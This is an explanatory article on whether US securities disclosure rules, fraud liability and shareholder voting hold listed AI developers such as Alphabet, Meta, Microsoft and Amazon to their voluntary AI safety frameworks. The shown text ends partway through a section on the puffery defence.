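# Whether a stock market listing holds technology companies to their AI safety promises

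## What listed companies owe investors and what they have promised on AI

A listed company is one whose shares trade on a stock exchange. In the United States, it must report publicly and regularly on its business and let shareholders vote on certain decisions, and it can be sued if it misleads investors. Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are all listed companies that develop advanced AI models. All four have made safety commitments, which are public promises about how they will test, limit or report on their AI. Safety commitments are voluntary unless the text below names a law that makes them binding.

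Some of the listed companies' competitors were private when they made much the same promises, and had far fewer investors and no public accounts. For a stock market listing to hold companies to safety promises that private developers are free to break, a listed company that breaks one must lose something that a private company would not, such as money in court or a vote at its annual meeting.

### What a listing requires

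The central document is the 10-K, the annual report that a US listed company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates company disclosure and shareholder voting materials. The 10-K contains audited accounts, a description of important lawsuits, and risk factors, which are warnings about what could harm the company. The chief executive and the chief financial officer each personally certify it. Whether a fact must be included depends largely on whether it is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably weigh it in deciding to buy, sell or vote. Many facts that the public would care about are not material.

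Between annual reports, the company files interim reports on Form 10-Q, traditionally one for each of the first three quarters. These contain unaudited accounts and any material changes in the company's risks. Form 8-K lists events that the company must report sooner, generally within four business days, including a bankruptcy, a major acquisition and the departure of a chief executive. Abandoning a safety commitment is not one of the listed events, though a company may report it on Form 8-K voluntarily.

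Shareholders also vote on directors, normally once a year. The corporate law of the company's home state and the rules of the exchange require the company to hold these elections. Before the meeting, the company sends shareholders a proxy statement listing what they will vote on. SEC Rule 14a-8 requires the company to include qualifying shareholder proposals, which are resolutions put to the vote by a shareholder rather than the board. Proposals on AI are nearly always advisory, so the board may ignore them even if a majority votes in favor.

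Enforcement is divided the same way. The SEC can investigate and seek penalties over a missing or misleading filing, the Justice Department can prosecute deliberate fraud, and investors can sue for their losses. The exchange can remove a company that breaks its rules. State courts can order a shareholder meeting that directors have put off. They also hear most derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, usually against its directors.

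None of these rules requires a company to tell investors whether it has kept its AI safety commitments. A company that covers the subject in its 10-K does so because it judged the subject material, or because leaving it out would have made another statement misleading.

### What binds private developers as well

Private developers are exempt from most of the reporting required of listed companies, but anti-fraud law still applies to what they tell investors. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the basis of most federal fraud suits by investors, covers shares registered on an exchange and "any security not so registered". The SEC's main anti-fraud rule under that section, Rule 10b-5, also applies to the purchase or sale of any security. In 2018 the SEC used these powers against Theranos, a blood-testing company that never listed, and its founder Elizabeth Holmes, over more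 than $700 million raised from investors. In 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping app, over claims that AI was completing purchases. Prosecutors alleged that human contractors were completing them. The same law would apply to a private AI developer that lied about its safety testing to raise money, provided the lie was material.

The ban on false statements to investors covers both listed and private companies, but investors in private companies find it harder to sue. Buyers of widely traded shares can usually invoke a presumption that the market price reflected the false statement, so thousands of them can sue together without each proving that they had read it. A private investor normally has to show that they relied on the statement itself. Private companies also have far fewer potential plaintiffs, and these investors often negotiate their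 own access to information and may want to join the next funding round.

Some newer duties apply whether or not a company is listed. The clearest case is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), its heaviest obligations fall on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These developers must write, implement and publish a framework for managing the risks of their models. The law firm ZwillGen warned developers that misleading statements could now bring civil liability. The state Attorney General enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Mondaq, *California Enacts SB 53*). Anthropic published its framework under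 the law in December 2025, when it was still private.

| Duty | Listed company | Private developer | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report (10-K) with risk factors | Yes | No | SEC |
| Interim and event reports (10-Q, 8-K) | Yes | No | SEC |
| Proxy statement, including qualifying shareholder proposals | Yes | No | SEC, federal courts |
| Election of directors | Yes, with published vote counts | Yes, but often settled by agreement among a few holders | State courts; also the exchange for listed companies |
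| No fraud in the sale of shares | Yes | Yes | SEC, Justice Department, investors |
| Directors' duties to the company, open to derivative suits | Yes | Yes | State courts |
| Published framework for severe AI risks under SB 53 | Yes, above the size thresholds | Yes, above the same thresholds | California Attorney General |

As an exception to the "No" entries, a private company must register with the SEC and start reporting, even if it never lists, once it has enough assets and enough shareholders of record (2,000, or 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise). Large private companies generally limit their shareholder numbers to stay below these thresholds.

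### Which developers are listed

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, and Anthropic then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Any comparison of listed and private companies should therefore treat Anthropic and xAI as private for most of the period in which these companies made their safety commitments.

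OpenAI is still private. It confidentially filed preliminary paperwork with the SEC in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), so the public cannot read it. The full registration document, the S-1, becomes public only later, before a company first sells shares on the market. In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready for an offering in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). By 1 December the expected date was the first half of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), and OpenAI was meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion from investors. OpenAI does not have to file a public 10-K, but the fraud rules cover what it tells those investors.

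### What the four companies have promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, along with three private developers (Anthropic, Inflection and OpenAI), made voluntary pledges to the White House. They promised to test new models internally and externally before release, protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They said they intended the pledges to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. It is unclear whether a state law such as SB 53 would count.

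At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and to publish safety frameworks, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A safety framework sets out which AI capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. All four companies link their frameworks to these commitments. Meta stated in an earlier version of its framework that it had signed them, Google DeepMind (2025) described them as an important step, and the frameworks of Microsoft and Amazon cite them.

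Most of the first frameworks appeared in February 2025, just in time for the Paris summit, which the Seoul text had set as the deadline. Google's first version is dated 17 May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. As of July 2026, Google DeepMind listed three further versions, the latest being its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Meta rewrote its document and renamed it the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is a one-year update. Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least annually, but the text is undated and Amazon does not appear to have replaced it.

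| Company | First framework | Latest version | A specific promise | A vague promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | May 2024 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Assess a new model for dangerous capabilities before its first external release, with an exception for low-risk releases | Keep safeguards proportionate, balancing safety against innovation |
| Meta | February 2025 | 2, 8 April 2026 | Publish a preparedness report for each open or closed release | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are acceptable |
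| Microsoft | February 2025 | February 2026 | Publish material revisions of the framework within 30 days of adopting them | Keep risks at an appropriate level |
| Amazon | February 2025 | No dated revision | Publish information on safety evaluations with each frontier model launch | Deploy no dangerous model without appropriate safeguards |

Meta's framework illustrates the difference between the last two columns, which matters for much of what follows. In one clause, Meta writes, "We will publish a preparedness report for each closed or open Frontier AI release". If Meta releases such a model and no report appears, outsiders can see the omission, but the clause requires publication only "in a timely manner", so they could disagree about whether a report is late. Another clause allows development of a model in the highest risk category to proceed "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable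 levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable. To show a breach, an outsider would need evidence that the company did not believe its own assessment or never made one.

The promises that would cost the most to keep are nearly all of the second sort. Microsoft undertakes to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", but its executive officers or their delegates decide what is sufficient. Google DeepMind may consider what rival models can already do when it judges whether a model open to misuse is safe enough to release. If a competitor has released an equally capable model with few safeguards, Google may treat the extra risk from its own release as low, so the standard can loosen without any change to Google's text.

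A precise promise can also be hard to check. Microsoft commits to screening the models its framework covers at least every six months, but outsiders do not see the screening. It also commits to publishing revisions within 30 days of adopting them, but the public may not know the adoption date. Promises like these are more useful to a plaintiff who can demand internal documents than to an analyst who has only public information.

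Some of the frameworks are also narrower than the Seoul pledge, under which companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Microsoft and Meta address both development and deployment. Amazon's promise covers only deployment. Google DeepMind allows further development without the safeguards it requires for release, as long as it judges the model's weights secure enough. A shareholder who wants to hold one of these companies to its promises therefore first has to establish whether the Seoul pledge or the company's own framework applies.

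Regulation may be prompting companies to revise these documents. In its change log, Microsoft describes the 2026 version as following the completion of an EU code of practice and of laws in New York and California, and several of the changes align the framework's scope and timing with regulation. Microsoft doesn't mention investors there. Companies also made such promises without being listed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first policy of this kind to September 2023, when Anthropic, then private, introduced its own. By December 2025, METR counted twelve developers with such policies, both listed and private. If listing has an effect, it should show up in how companies keep their promises.

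### Three ways a listing could bind

Mandatory disclosure is one way a listing could hold a company to its safety promises. A company has to warn investors of material risks, so a reader can compare its 10-K with its safety framework and look for places where they disagree. If the company assures the public that its models are under control but warns shareholders that they may not be, critics can quote the contradiction. But materiality concerns the investor's decision, and a harm that falls mostly on outsiders may barely affect the share price. A fine under SB 53 would hardly ever be material on its own. The smallest company in the law's top tier has revenue of just over $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue, and a far smaller share of Alphabet's or Microsoft's. Google DeepMind aims to inform government authorities if a model poses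 an unmitigated and "material" risk to public safety, but that is a different test from the SEC's and involves no duty to tell shareholders.

Liability for false statements is the second route. If a company tells the market that it tests every model before release, and it does not, investors who lose money when the truth comes out may have a claim. But courts dismiss claims based on puffery, meaning statements too vague or promotional to count as factual claims that investors relied on, and a promise to keep risks "acceptable" could easily count as puffery. This gives company lawyers a reason to remove numbers and deadlines from a safety framework before the company publishes it. Liability could therefore lead companies to make vaguer promises without keeping them any better. A listed company would have a stronger reason to do this than a private one because it has more potential plaintiffs.

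Lastly, shareholders can vote for a proposal asking for better reporting on AI risks, or against directors they hold responsible. At Alphabet and Meta, dual-class shares weaken this option because some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others. The frameworks differ in how closely they involve the board in important decisions. Microsoft places its framework under board oversight, and Meta gives its board oversight of product and regulatory compliance. The governance section of Amazon's framework mentions no one above senior leadership, so shareholders' influence over the framework is indirect. They elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the executives decide whether a model's safeguards are appropriate.

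## Checking an AI safety promise against the annual report

The SEC publishes every 10-K free of charge in an online database called EDGAR, so anyone can compare what a company promises the public about AI with what it tells investors. The check has five steps:

1. Find the promise, and copy its exact wording and date. Companies revise their safety frameworks, so use the version that was in force when the company filed its 10-K.
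2. Find the passages on AI in the 10-K. Most are among the risk factors (Item 1A), but the description of the business (Item 1) and management's discussion of results (Item 7) can also contain claims about safety.
3. See whether the company names the promise. If it refers investors to a particular framework, they have something definite to hold it to. A phrase like "responsible AI" gives them very little.
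4. Compare the text with last year's. Companies reuse most of their risk factors, so a word-by-word comparison quickly shows what their lawyers have added or removed.
5. Look for anything that has already happened. A company that writes that its AI "could" cause some harm, when it already has, may be misleading investors, although federal appeals courts disagree about when this makes it liable.

A company may have had no duty to discuss its AI safety promise in the annual report, so finding nothing there does not show that it broke the promise or hid anything.

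### What the rules call for

The risk factor rule is Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements. According to the text in FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors*, a company must describe the material risks of investing in it and explain how each one affects the company or its securities. The SEC discourages companies from listing risks that would apply to any business. If the discussion is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary.

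Item 105 is therefore about harm to the company. If a chatbot helps someone build a weapon, the risk factors are the lawsuits, fines and lost customers that might follow, not the resulting injuries themselves.

Item 303, which covers management's discussion of results, requires companies to describe known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income, according to Deloitte's *Subpart 229.300 — Financial Information*. A company might therefore have to discuss its safety framework if following it were expensive. If Google held back a major model for six months because it had failed a safety test, and expected cloud revenue to suffer, Alphabet would probably have to tell investors. If Google skipped the test and released the model on time, Alphabet would have no fall in revenue to explain. Item 303 is therefore more likely to lead a company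 to disclose a costly promise it kept than one it quietly broke.

Item 407(h) requires a company to describe its directors' role in overseeing risk, including how they do so. It does not mention AI specifically. Companies generally put this description in the proxy statement, and Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025 incorporates parts of that statement by reference. Checking whether directors oversee a safety framework therefore requires reading both documents.

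Items 105 and 303 both depend on materiality, the reasonable-investor test that the Supreme Court set out in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the court told judges to weigh an uncertain event's probability against its magnitude. A 1 per cent chance of a $50 billion loss has an expected cost of $500 million. Alphabet estimates that outside investors' shares were worth about $1.9 trillion in June 2025, so that cost would be less than 0.03 per cent of their holdings. The court set no numerical threshold, but a risk has to be very large before it matters much to the owners of a company this size.

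The test also leaves out most of the damage from a very large accident, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If an AI system caused $10 trillion of damage, Alphabet's outside shareholders would lose at most $1.9 trillion, and most of the rest would fall on people with no stake in the company. Their losses matter for the 10-K only to the extent that they hurt the company through courts, regulators or customers.

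If a company thinks an accident that would bankrupt it is reasonably likely, it has to warn investors, because few things matter more to them. If its annual report contains no such warning, outsiders can't tell whether management considers the probability too low to matter or its lawyers think a general sentence about "unintended consequences" is enough.

*Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026) proposes that the SEC issue guidance limiting materiality to matters that may affect a company's economic value. It was published by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group drawn from finance, business, law and universities. Under the proposal, companies would not have to consider issues that are socially or politically important but not tied to that value. For AI safety, this would mostly confirm how companies already write their annual reports.

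### What 30,000 filings contain

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this check to nearly the whole US market. The researchers collected the 10-Ks for the reporting years 2020 to 2024, more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies, and searched them for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". They found about 110,000 matches and read a random sample of 385, of which only two were not about AI.

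The proportion of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024. Most of the increase came in the last two years, after the release of ChatGPT. However, the researchers counted an average of only 2.7 different sentences on AI risk per company for 2024. Of all companies, 26 per cent listed AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business, which suggests that many of them were adding a standard warning.

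The researchers sorted 444 sentences on AI risk from 50 companies' filings for 2024 by subject. Two of them classified each sentence independently and then settled their disagreements. The sample included the ten largest listed US technology companies, among them Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. These ten wrote an average of 17 sentences about legal risks from AI, 11 about competition and eight about harms to society such as misuse or discrimination. A sentence could count under more than one heading. Safety frameworks are about dangerous AI capabilities, but none of the 50 companies disclosed anything that the researchers classed as one.

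The researchers also found that much of the text was generic, and that the big technology companies tended to blame social harms on other people's misuse of their products. Meta, for instance, warned that it might lack "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" using its AI. This warning is about control over users, but Meta's safety framework also has to cover what the models themselves can do.

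The count of filings is more reliable than the findings about content. The researchers had no systematic measure of how generic a passage was, so they relied on their own reading. Their search terms did not include "frontier model" or "large language model", so they would have missed a warning that used only those words. They also reported no disclosures about AI displacing workers, although Alphabet's AI risk factor lists employment among the things its AI might harm. Presumably they did not count a single word in a list, so it is safer to read "absent" as meaning that no company discussed the subject at any length.

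The finding on dangerous capabilities also does not show whether companies warned of catastrophic misuse, because the researchers' classification puts weapons development and mass harm in the same category as ordinary cyberattacks, which companies mention routinely.

### How the four companies describe AI risk

The table compares Alphabet's filing for 2025 with the other three companies' filings for 2024, the year that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined. Meta and Amazon have since filed for 2025, and Microsoft for the year to June 2026, so those newer filings are a better starting point for anyone running the check now.

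| Company | Filing | AI harms named | AI policy mentioned | Dangerous AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 2025 | Harmful content, inaccuracy, discrimination, infringement, defamation, privacy, cybersecurity, protection of minors; effects on human rights and employment | "AI principles", in the description of the business; no safety framework in the AI risk factor | Not in the AI risk factor |
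| Meta | 2024 | Harmful content, misinformation, bias, infringement, privacy, cybersecurity; misuse of its models by third parties | No safety framework; Meta published its first one days after filing | None found by the researchers |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2024 | Flawed algorithms, biased data, offensive or inaccurate output, harm to individuals or society | "Responsible AI" policies, in general terms; its first framework came later | None found by the researchers |
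| Amazon | 2024 | Mainly stronger competition; no risk factor devoted to AI | No safety framework; Amazon published its first one the same month | None found by the researchers |

Timing explains some of the missing references to frameworks. When the companies filed their annual reports for 2024, only Google's framework had been in place for long. The newer filings are a fairer test, and Alphabet's shows what the five steps can find.

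Alphabet's risk factors run from page 9 to page 23, within the 15 pages that the SEC allows without a summary. The one on AI is two paragraphs long, or about 200 words. It first lists possible harms, nearly all of them familiar from the internet before generative AI. It then explains how each harm could hurt the company, as Item 105 requires. Alphabet writes that its AI tools may negatively affect human rights, privacy and employment, and that this may lead to lawsuits, reputational damage and regulatory scrutiny that "could harm our business".

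The closest the passage comes to a safety commitment is Alphabet's statement that it has "already devoted" significant resources to developing, testing and maintaining its products. Alphabet adds that it may not be able to find or fix every problem before it arises. This is consistent with Google DeepMind's promise to assess new models for dangerous capabilities before release, since testing can miss things, but Alphabet could have written the same passage if that promise had never been made. The risk factor doesn't mention that Google had published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, or what it had undertaken to do when a model reached one.

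Some of the text must be new since the previous filing because it describes events of 2025. In its section on regulation, Alphabet says that laws passed that year in California and New York impose safety and reporting obligations on developers of frontier models, and it gives them as examples of laws that might raise its costs or expose it to liability. But its AI risk factor doesn't mention the company's existing safety framework.

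Alphabet's annual report describes other problems that have already happened, but its AI risk factor describes only what might happen. On cybersecurity, Alphabet writes that it experiences attacks "on a regular basis" and has discovered errors in its code after releasing it. It also admits that its devices have had quality problems and that its brands have suffered. In the AI risk factor, by contrast, its products "may give rise to" risks, and its use of AI "could subject" it to legal action. Since Alphabet discloses past problems elsewhere, a reader might ask whether it had no AI problems to report or only none that it considered material.

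### Google's weapons pledge

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons is a good test of the procedure because the wording was specific and the company withdrew it at almost the same time as it filed a 10-K.

In June 2018, Google published a set of AI principles in response to protests by thousands of employees against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google promised not to pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. On 4 February 2025, Google published new principles that replaced the list with a more general commitment to use appropriate human oversight and stay in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

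Alphabet announced its 2024 results the same day and filed its 10-K on 5 February. In that filing's AI risk factor, Alphabet warned that some uses of AI would present ethical issues and that unintended uses might affect human rights, but it did not mention weapons. The 10-K for 2025 was the first to cover a period in which Google had worked without the pledge, and its warning was almost the same. Alphabet wrote in that filing's business description that its approach to AI was "guided by our AI principles", but did not say there that the principles had changed during the year.

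A reader who compared the two AI risk factors word by word would therefore have missed the most widely reported change in Google's AI policy in years. The change was obvious from the old and new versions of Google's principles.

Alphabet probably had no duty to point out that it had dropped its weapons pledge. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Google a contract for AI work worth up to $200 million. Alphabet's revenue in 2024 was about $350 billion, so even if Google received the full amount in a single year, it would come to less than 0.1 per cent of sales. Investors might also disagree about whether dropping the pledge was bad news, since it opened up a market but risked another staff revolt. Alphabet's shares fell by about 7 per cent on 5 February 2025, but investors had just learned that cloud revenue was below expectations and that the company planned to spend $75 billion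 on investment that year, so nobody can tell how much of the fall, if any, was a reaction to the pledge being dropped.

The sentence about AI principles is probably safe in law but harder to defend as information. It is true, since Google does have AI principles, but a shareholder who remembered the 2018 version would have been wrong about what they contained. When a 10-K names a policy, the reader should check the current text, because the policy may have changed while keeping its name.

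### Do risk factors protect the company or discipline it?

One view is that companies write risk factors mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Federal law shields a company from liability for many forecasts if it accompanies them with "meaningful cautionary statements", so every extra warning slightly reduces the legal risk of an optimistic forecast. Alphabet's 10-K opens with a note that its forward-looking statements are subject to the risks in Item 1A. On this view, readers can learn from an AI risk factor which lawsuits the company is worried about, but very little about how safe its models are.

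SEC chairman Paul Atkins largely agrees. In a speech on 17 February 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival and Disclosure*, he recalled voting as a commissioner in 2005 to extend risk factors to annual reports. He and his colleagues had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night", but he complained that they got "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers".

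An earlier attempt at reform supports him. In 2020 the SEC amended Item 105 to steer companies towards the risks that reasonable investors would consider important, and it expected risk sections to become less generic and perhaps shorter, according to the National Law Review. The average number of risk factors kept rising, reaching nearly 32 per company in 2023, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation. Companies apparently thought that the danger of leaving out a risk outweighed any benefit of brevity.

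Investors who defend the present system argue that liability makes the filings trustworthy. The New York City Comptroller's Office told the SEC that "liability drives reliability," according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*. The argument has some merit, because chief executives personally certify the 10-K, and a company that had to disclose a risk would first need someone to identify it.

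The best evidence that disclosure can discipline companies comes from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, which wants less of it. The committee objects that each specific item in Regulation S-K forces a company to set up a process for collecting the information and deciding whether it is material. It makes a similar complaint about the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rules, which require companies to describe how they manage cyber threats and to report material incidents within four business days. In the committee's view, such requirements may do more to influence companies' behavior than to inform investors, but for AI safety that influence would be the reason to want them.

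But this argument supports specific disclosure rules, and there are none for AI safety. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend that the SEC consider some modeled on the cybersecurity rules. They acknowledge that companies wrote more about cyber risks after the SEC issued guidance, but that researchers still disagree about whether the quality improved. For now, each company decides how much to disclose about AI, and the evidence fits the protective view much better. If one of Alphabet's models failed a safety test, the company's AI risk factor could hardly embarrass it, because Alphabet has already warned there that it might not catch every failure.

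### The SEC's plans to change the rules

The SEC has moved away from anything like an AI safety rule in 2026. On 13 January, Chair Atkins opened a review of all of Regulation S-K (*SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). The director of the SEC's corporation finance division then asked the public for specific ways to cut immaterial disclosures (Jones Day, *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*, 2026).

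In his February speech, Atkins floated two ideas for risk factors. The SEC or the companies could publish a list of risks that affect nearly everyone, such as natural disasters, so that each company's 10-K would only have to cover its own particular risks. Alternatively, the SEC could create a safe harbor, which would protect companies from liability for failing to disclose the effects of publicized events that are likely to affect most companies. Neither idea would do much harm to AI disclosure. Most companies do not train frontier models, so neither the list nor the safe harbor would cover the dangers of training them. If the changes removed some generic risks from 10-Ks, the text about AI might become easier to find.

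The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation has proposed a broader safe harbor, which would protect a company that leaves out a risk not expected to have a "materially disproportionate effect" on it compared with "similarly situated companies". For Alphabet, the similar companies could well be other developers of advanced AI. If they all face roughly the same chance of losing control of a model, none is disproportionately exposed, and each could omit that risk. The committee's own examples are broad economic and geopolitical conditions, so it may not intend this result, but a company's lawyers could argue for it.

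Board oversight could also become harder to check. The committee lists Item 407, which includes the rule on the board's role in risk oversight, among the items the SEC should consider narrowing or eliminating. Atkins has criticized other parts of Item 407 as "regulation by shaming", arguing that companies adopt practices they don't need so they won't have to explain why they lack them.

So far none of this has changed the rules for AI risk. The SEC's main proposal from the review came on 13 November and concerns executive pay. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not list Item 105, 303 or 407 among the provisions to be amended. The proposal is not final, and existing disclosure requirements remain in effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). Companies can therefore expect to write their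 next 10-Ks under the present risk factor rule.

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed a separate change that would let companies update their warnings less often. They could replace their three quarterly 10-Qs with a single half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026). Quarterly reporting would remain the default, and a company would choose the alternative each year by ticking a box on its 10-K. Companies would still file annual reports and 8-Ks. Sagalow (2026), in *Should advisors even care if SEC green-lights semiannual reporting*, still described the plan as a proposal in late June, and the SEC appears not to have issued a final rule by early December.

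The change would affect the fifth step of the check, because companies use the 10-Q to update their risk factors between annual reports. A large company whose financial year ends in December would have to file its half-yearly report by 9 August and its 10-K by 1 March, so it could go nearly seven months without a regular filing. Under the present rules, the longest gap between deadlines is less than four months. If a model caused a serious incident in late August of a kind not listed in Form 8-K, investors might wait until the following year for a revised warning.

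The four companies may well keep reporting quarterly even if the SEC adopts the rule. Morgan Lewis expects analysts to press for it. The firm also notes that companies that often raise money in the markets may need quarterly figures anyway, partly because auditors generally can't give underwriters the usual assurances more than 135 days after their last review. A newly listed AI developer could use its registration statement to choose half-yearly reports from the start.

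## Suing over a false or broken AI promise

A company that breaks a promise to follow its own safety framework has defrauded investors only if it told them something false, and they can recover money only if the falsehood caused them a loss. Investors who overpaid for shares usually sue together in a class action under Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5. Shareholders can also bring a derivative suit against the directors for failing to supervise the company, but any money recovered goes to the company.

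### What investors have to prove

Judge Ikuta (2021), in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*, listed six elements of a fraud claim: a materially false or misleading statement; "scienter", meaning that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless to almost the same degree; a connection between the statement and the trading of shares; reliance on the statement; a financial loss; and proof that the falsehood caused the loss. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 makes the first two harder to plead. The complaint must identify each misleading statement and give specific facts that support a "strong inference" of intent, generally before the investors can demand internal documents.

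Many cases are dismissed. NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2026) counted 105 federal class actions that ended in the first half of 2026, of which 65 were dismissed and 40 settled. Juries decided three cases in the same period, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026). That was unusually many, since no earlier year after 2009 had more than one trial.

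Two of the promises described earlier show how the elements work. Google DeepMind promised to assess new models for dangerous capabilities before release, and Meta promised to continue developing its riskiest models only if the risks were "within acceptable levels". Suppose that Google released a powerful model without assessing it, that Meta kept developing a model its executives thought too dangerous, and that both companies kept this secret.

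Google's promise is about the future, so breaking it would not make it false when Google published it. The investors would have to show that Google never meant to keep it, or find another statement that was false when made. The best place to look is in the documents Google published with the model. If Google claimed there that it had completed the assessment when it had not, that would be a false statement of fact and a much better basis for a suit than the framework.

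Meta's promise depends on an opinion about what is acceptable. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, or leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Any evidence that Meta had done either would be inside the company.

Materiality is less of an obstacle than the size of these companies suggests. Alphabet argued that a privacy bug was immaterial because it had harmed no users and revenue had kept growing. Ikuta rejected this, partly because Alphabet's executives had often told the public that the business depended on users' trust. Plaintiffs can make the same argument against an AI developer that advertises its safety to customers. But the more general the promise, the less a court will believe that investors cared about it. Meta's "acceptable levels" would probably be too general.

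To assess scienter, a judge compares the investors' explanation with the innocent ones, and the investors' must be at least as convincing. Google's exception for low-risk releases supplies an innocent explanation, because it would not be fraud if staff had honestly but wrongly classed the model as low-risk. The investors would also have to show that somebody senior knew, because a company's intent is generally that of its senior officers. A test report that only a research team had seen would not be enough.

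The statement doesn't have to be in an SEC filing, which makes its connection with trading easier to show. In the long-running suit over Facebook's privacy promises, the surviving claims include some based on the site's terms of service, a blog post and Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress, according to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). In 2024 a federal judge in New York let the SEC sue the software company SolarWinds over a "Security Statement" on its website that described its password rules and access controls to customers. The SEC dropped that case in November 2025. A safety framework on a company's website could presumably count too.

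Investors in a listed company can normally rely on the presumption, described earlier, that the market price reflected the false statement. The company can rebut this presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price. In a 2021 case against Goldman Sachs, the Supreme Court told judges to consider how generic the statement was. Goldman had written that "integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business", and in 2023 an appeals court ruled that the investors could not sue as a class because the link between such general language and the later bad news was too weak. Meta could likewise argue that its promise was too general to have affected the price.

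Finally, the investors must have lost money because of the falsehood. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that paying an inflated price is not enough. The share price normally has to fall when the truth comes out. The falls that lead to these suits are large, with a median of 23 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Cornerstone Research. If Google's share price did not fall when investors learned that the company had skipped an assessment, the claim would fail however strong the evidence of lying.

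This makes the promises that are easiest for outsiders to check a poor basis for a securities suit. If Meta failed to publish one of its promised preparedness reports, the omission would be public, and the share price would react then or not at all. Nothing hidden would be left to come out later, so there would probably be no fraud. A false claim about a secret test would be a good basis for a suit, but it will only come to light through a leak, an investigation or an accident.

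### Puffery, plans and silence

Even a well-documented complaint has to survive three common defenses.

The first is puffery. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Washington State, the leading case on corporate codes of conduct is a 2017 ruling on Hewlett-Packard. The company's chief executive, Mark Hurd, had resigned after an inquiry into his relationship with a contractor and his expense claims. Investors sued because the company had promoted its ethical standards while he was breaking them. The court held that the code was "transparently aspirational" because it told employees how to behave without guaranteeing that they all would.

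Ikuta relied on that ruling when considering Google's assurances about privacy. Executives had described a "very robust and strong privacy program" and a longstanding commitment to protecting users' data, allegedly while the company was concealing the bug. The court dismissed the claims based on those assurances because the assurances were too vague to be statements of fact, even though it was willing to believe that Alphabet had hidden the problem.

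Some codes do contain statements of fact. In 2018 a New York judge allowed investors to sue Signet Jewelers, whose code of conduct claimed that it based employment decisions on merit and offered confidential ways to report misconduct. The complaint alleged that executives demanded sexual favors and that women who reported harassment faced retaliation. Signet settled for $240 million in 2020. The court in the Facebook case made a similar distinction. Investors could not sue over Facebook's claims that its priorities matched European privacy law, but they could sue over "We respected the privacy settings that people had in place," which a court can test by looking at what Facebook did with the settings.

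A commitment to "responsible development" of AI is almost certainly puffery, while a statement like "We tested this model for its ability to help build biological weapons before releasing it" almost certainly isn't. Most of the language in safety frameworks falls between the two, and an executive can make a sentence harder to sue over by adding "as appropriate".

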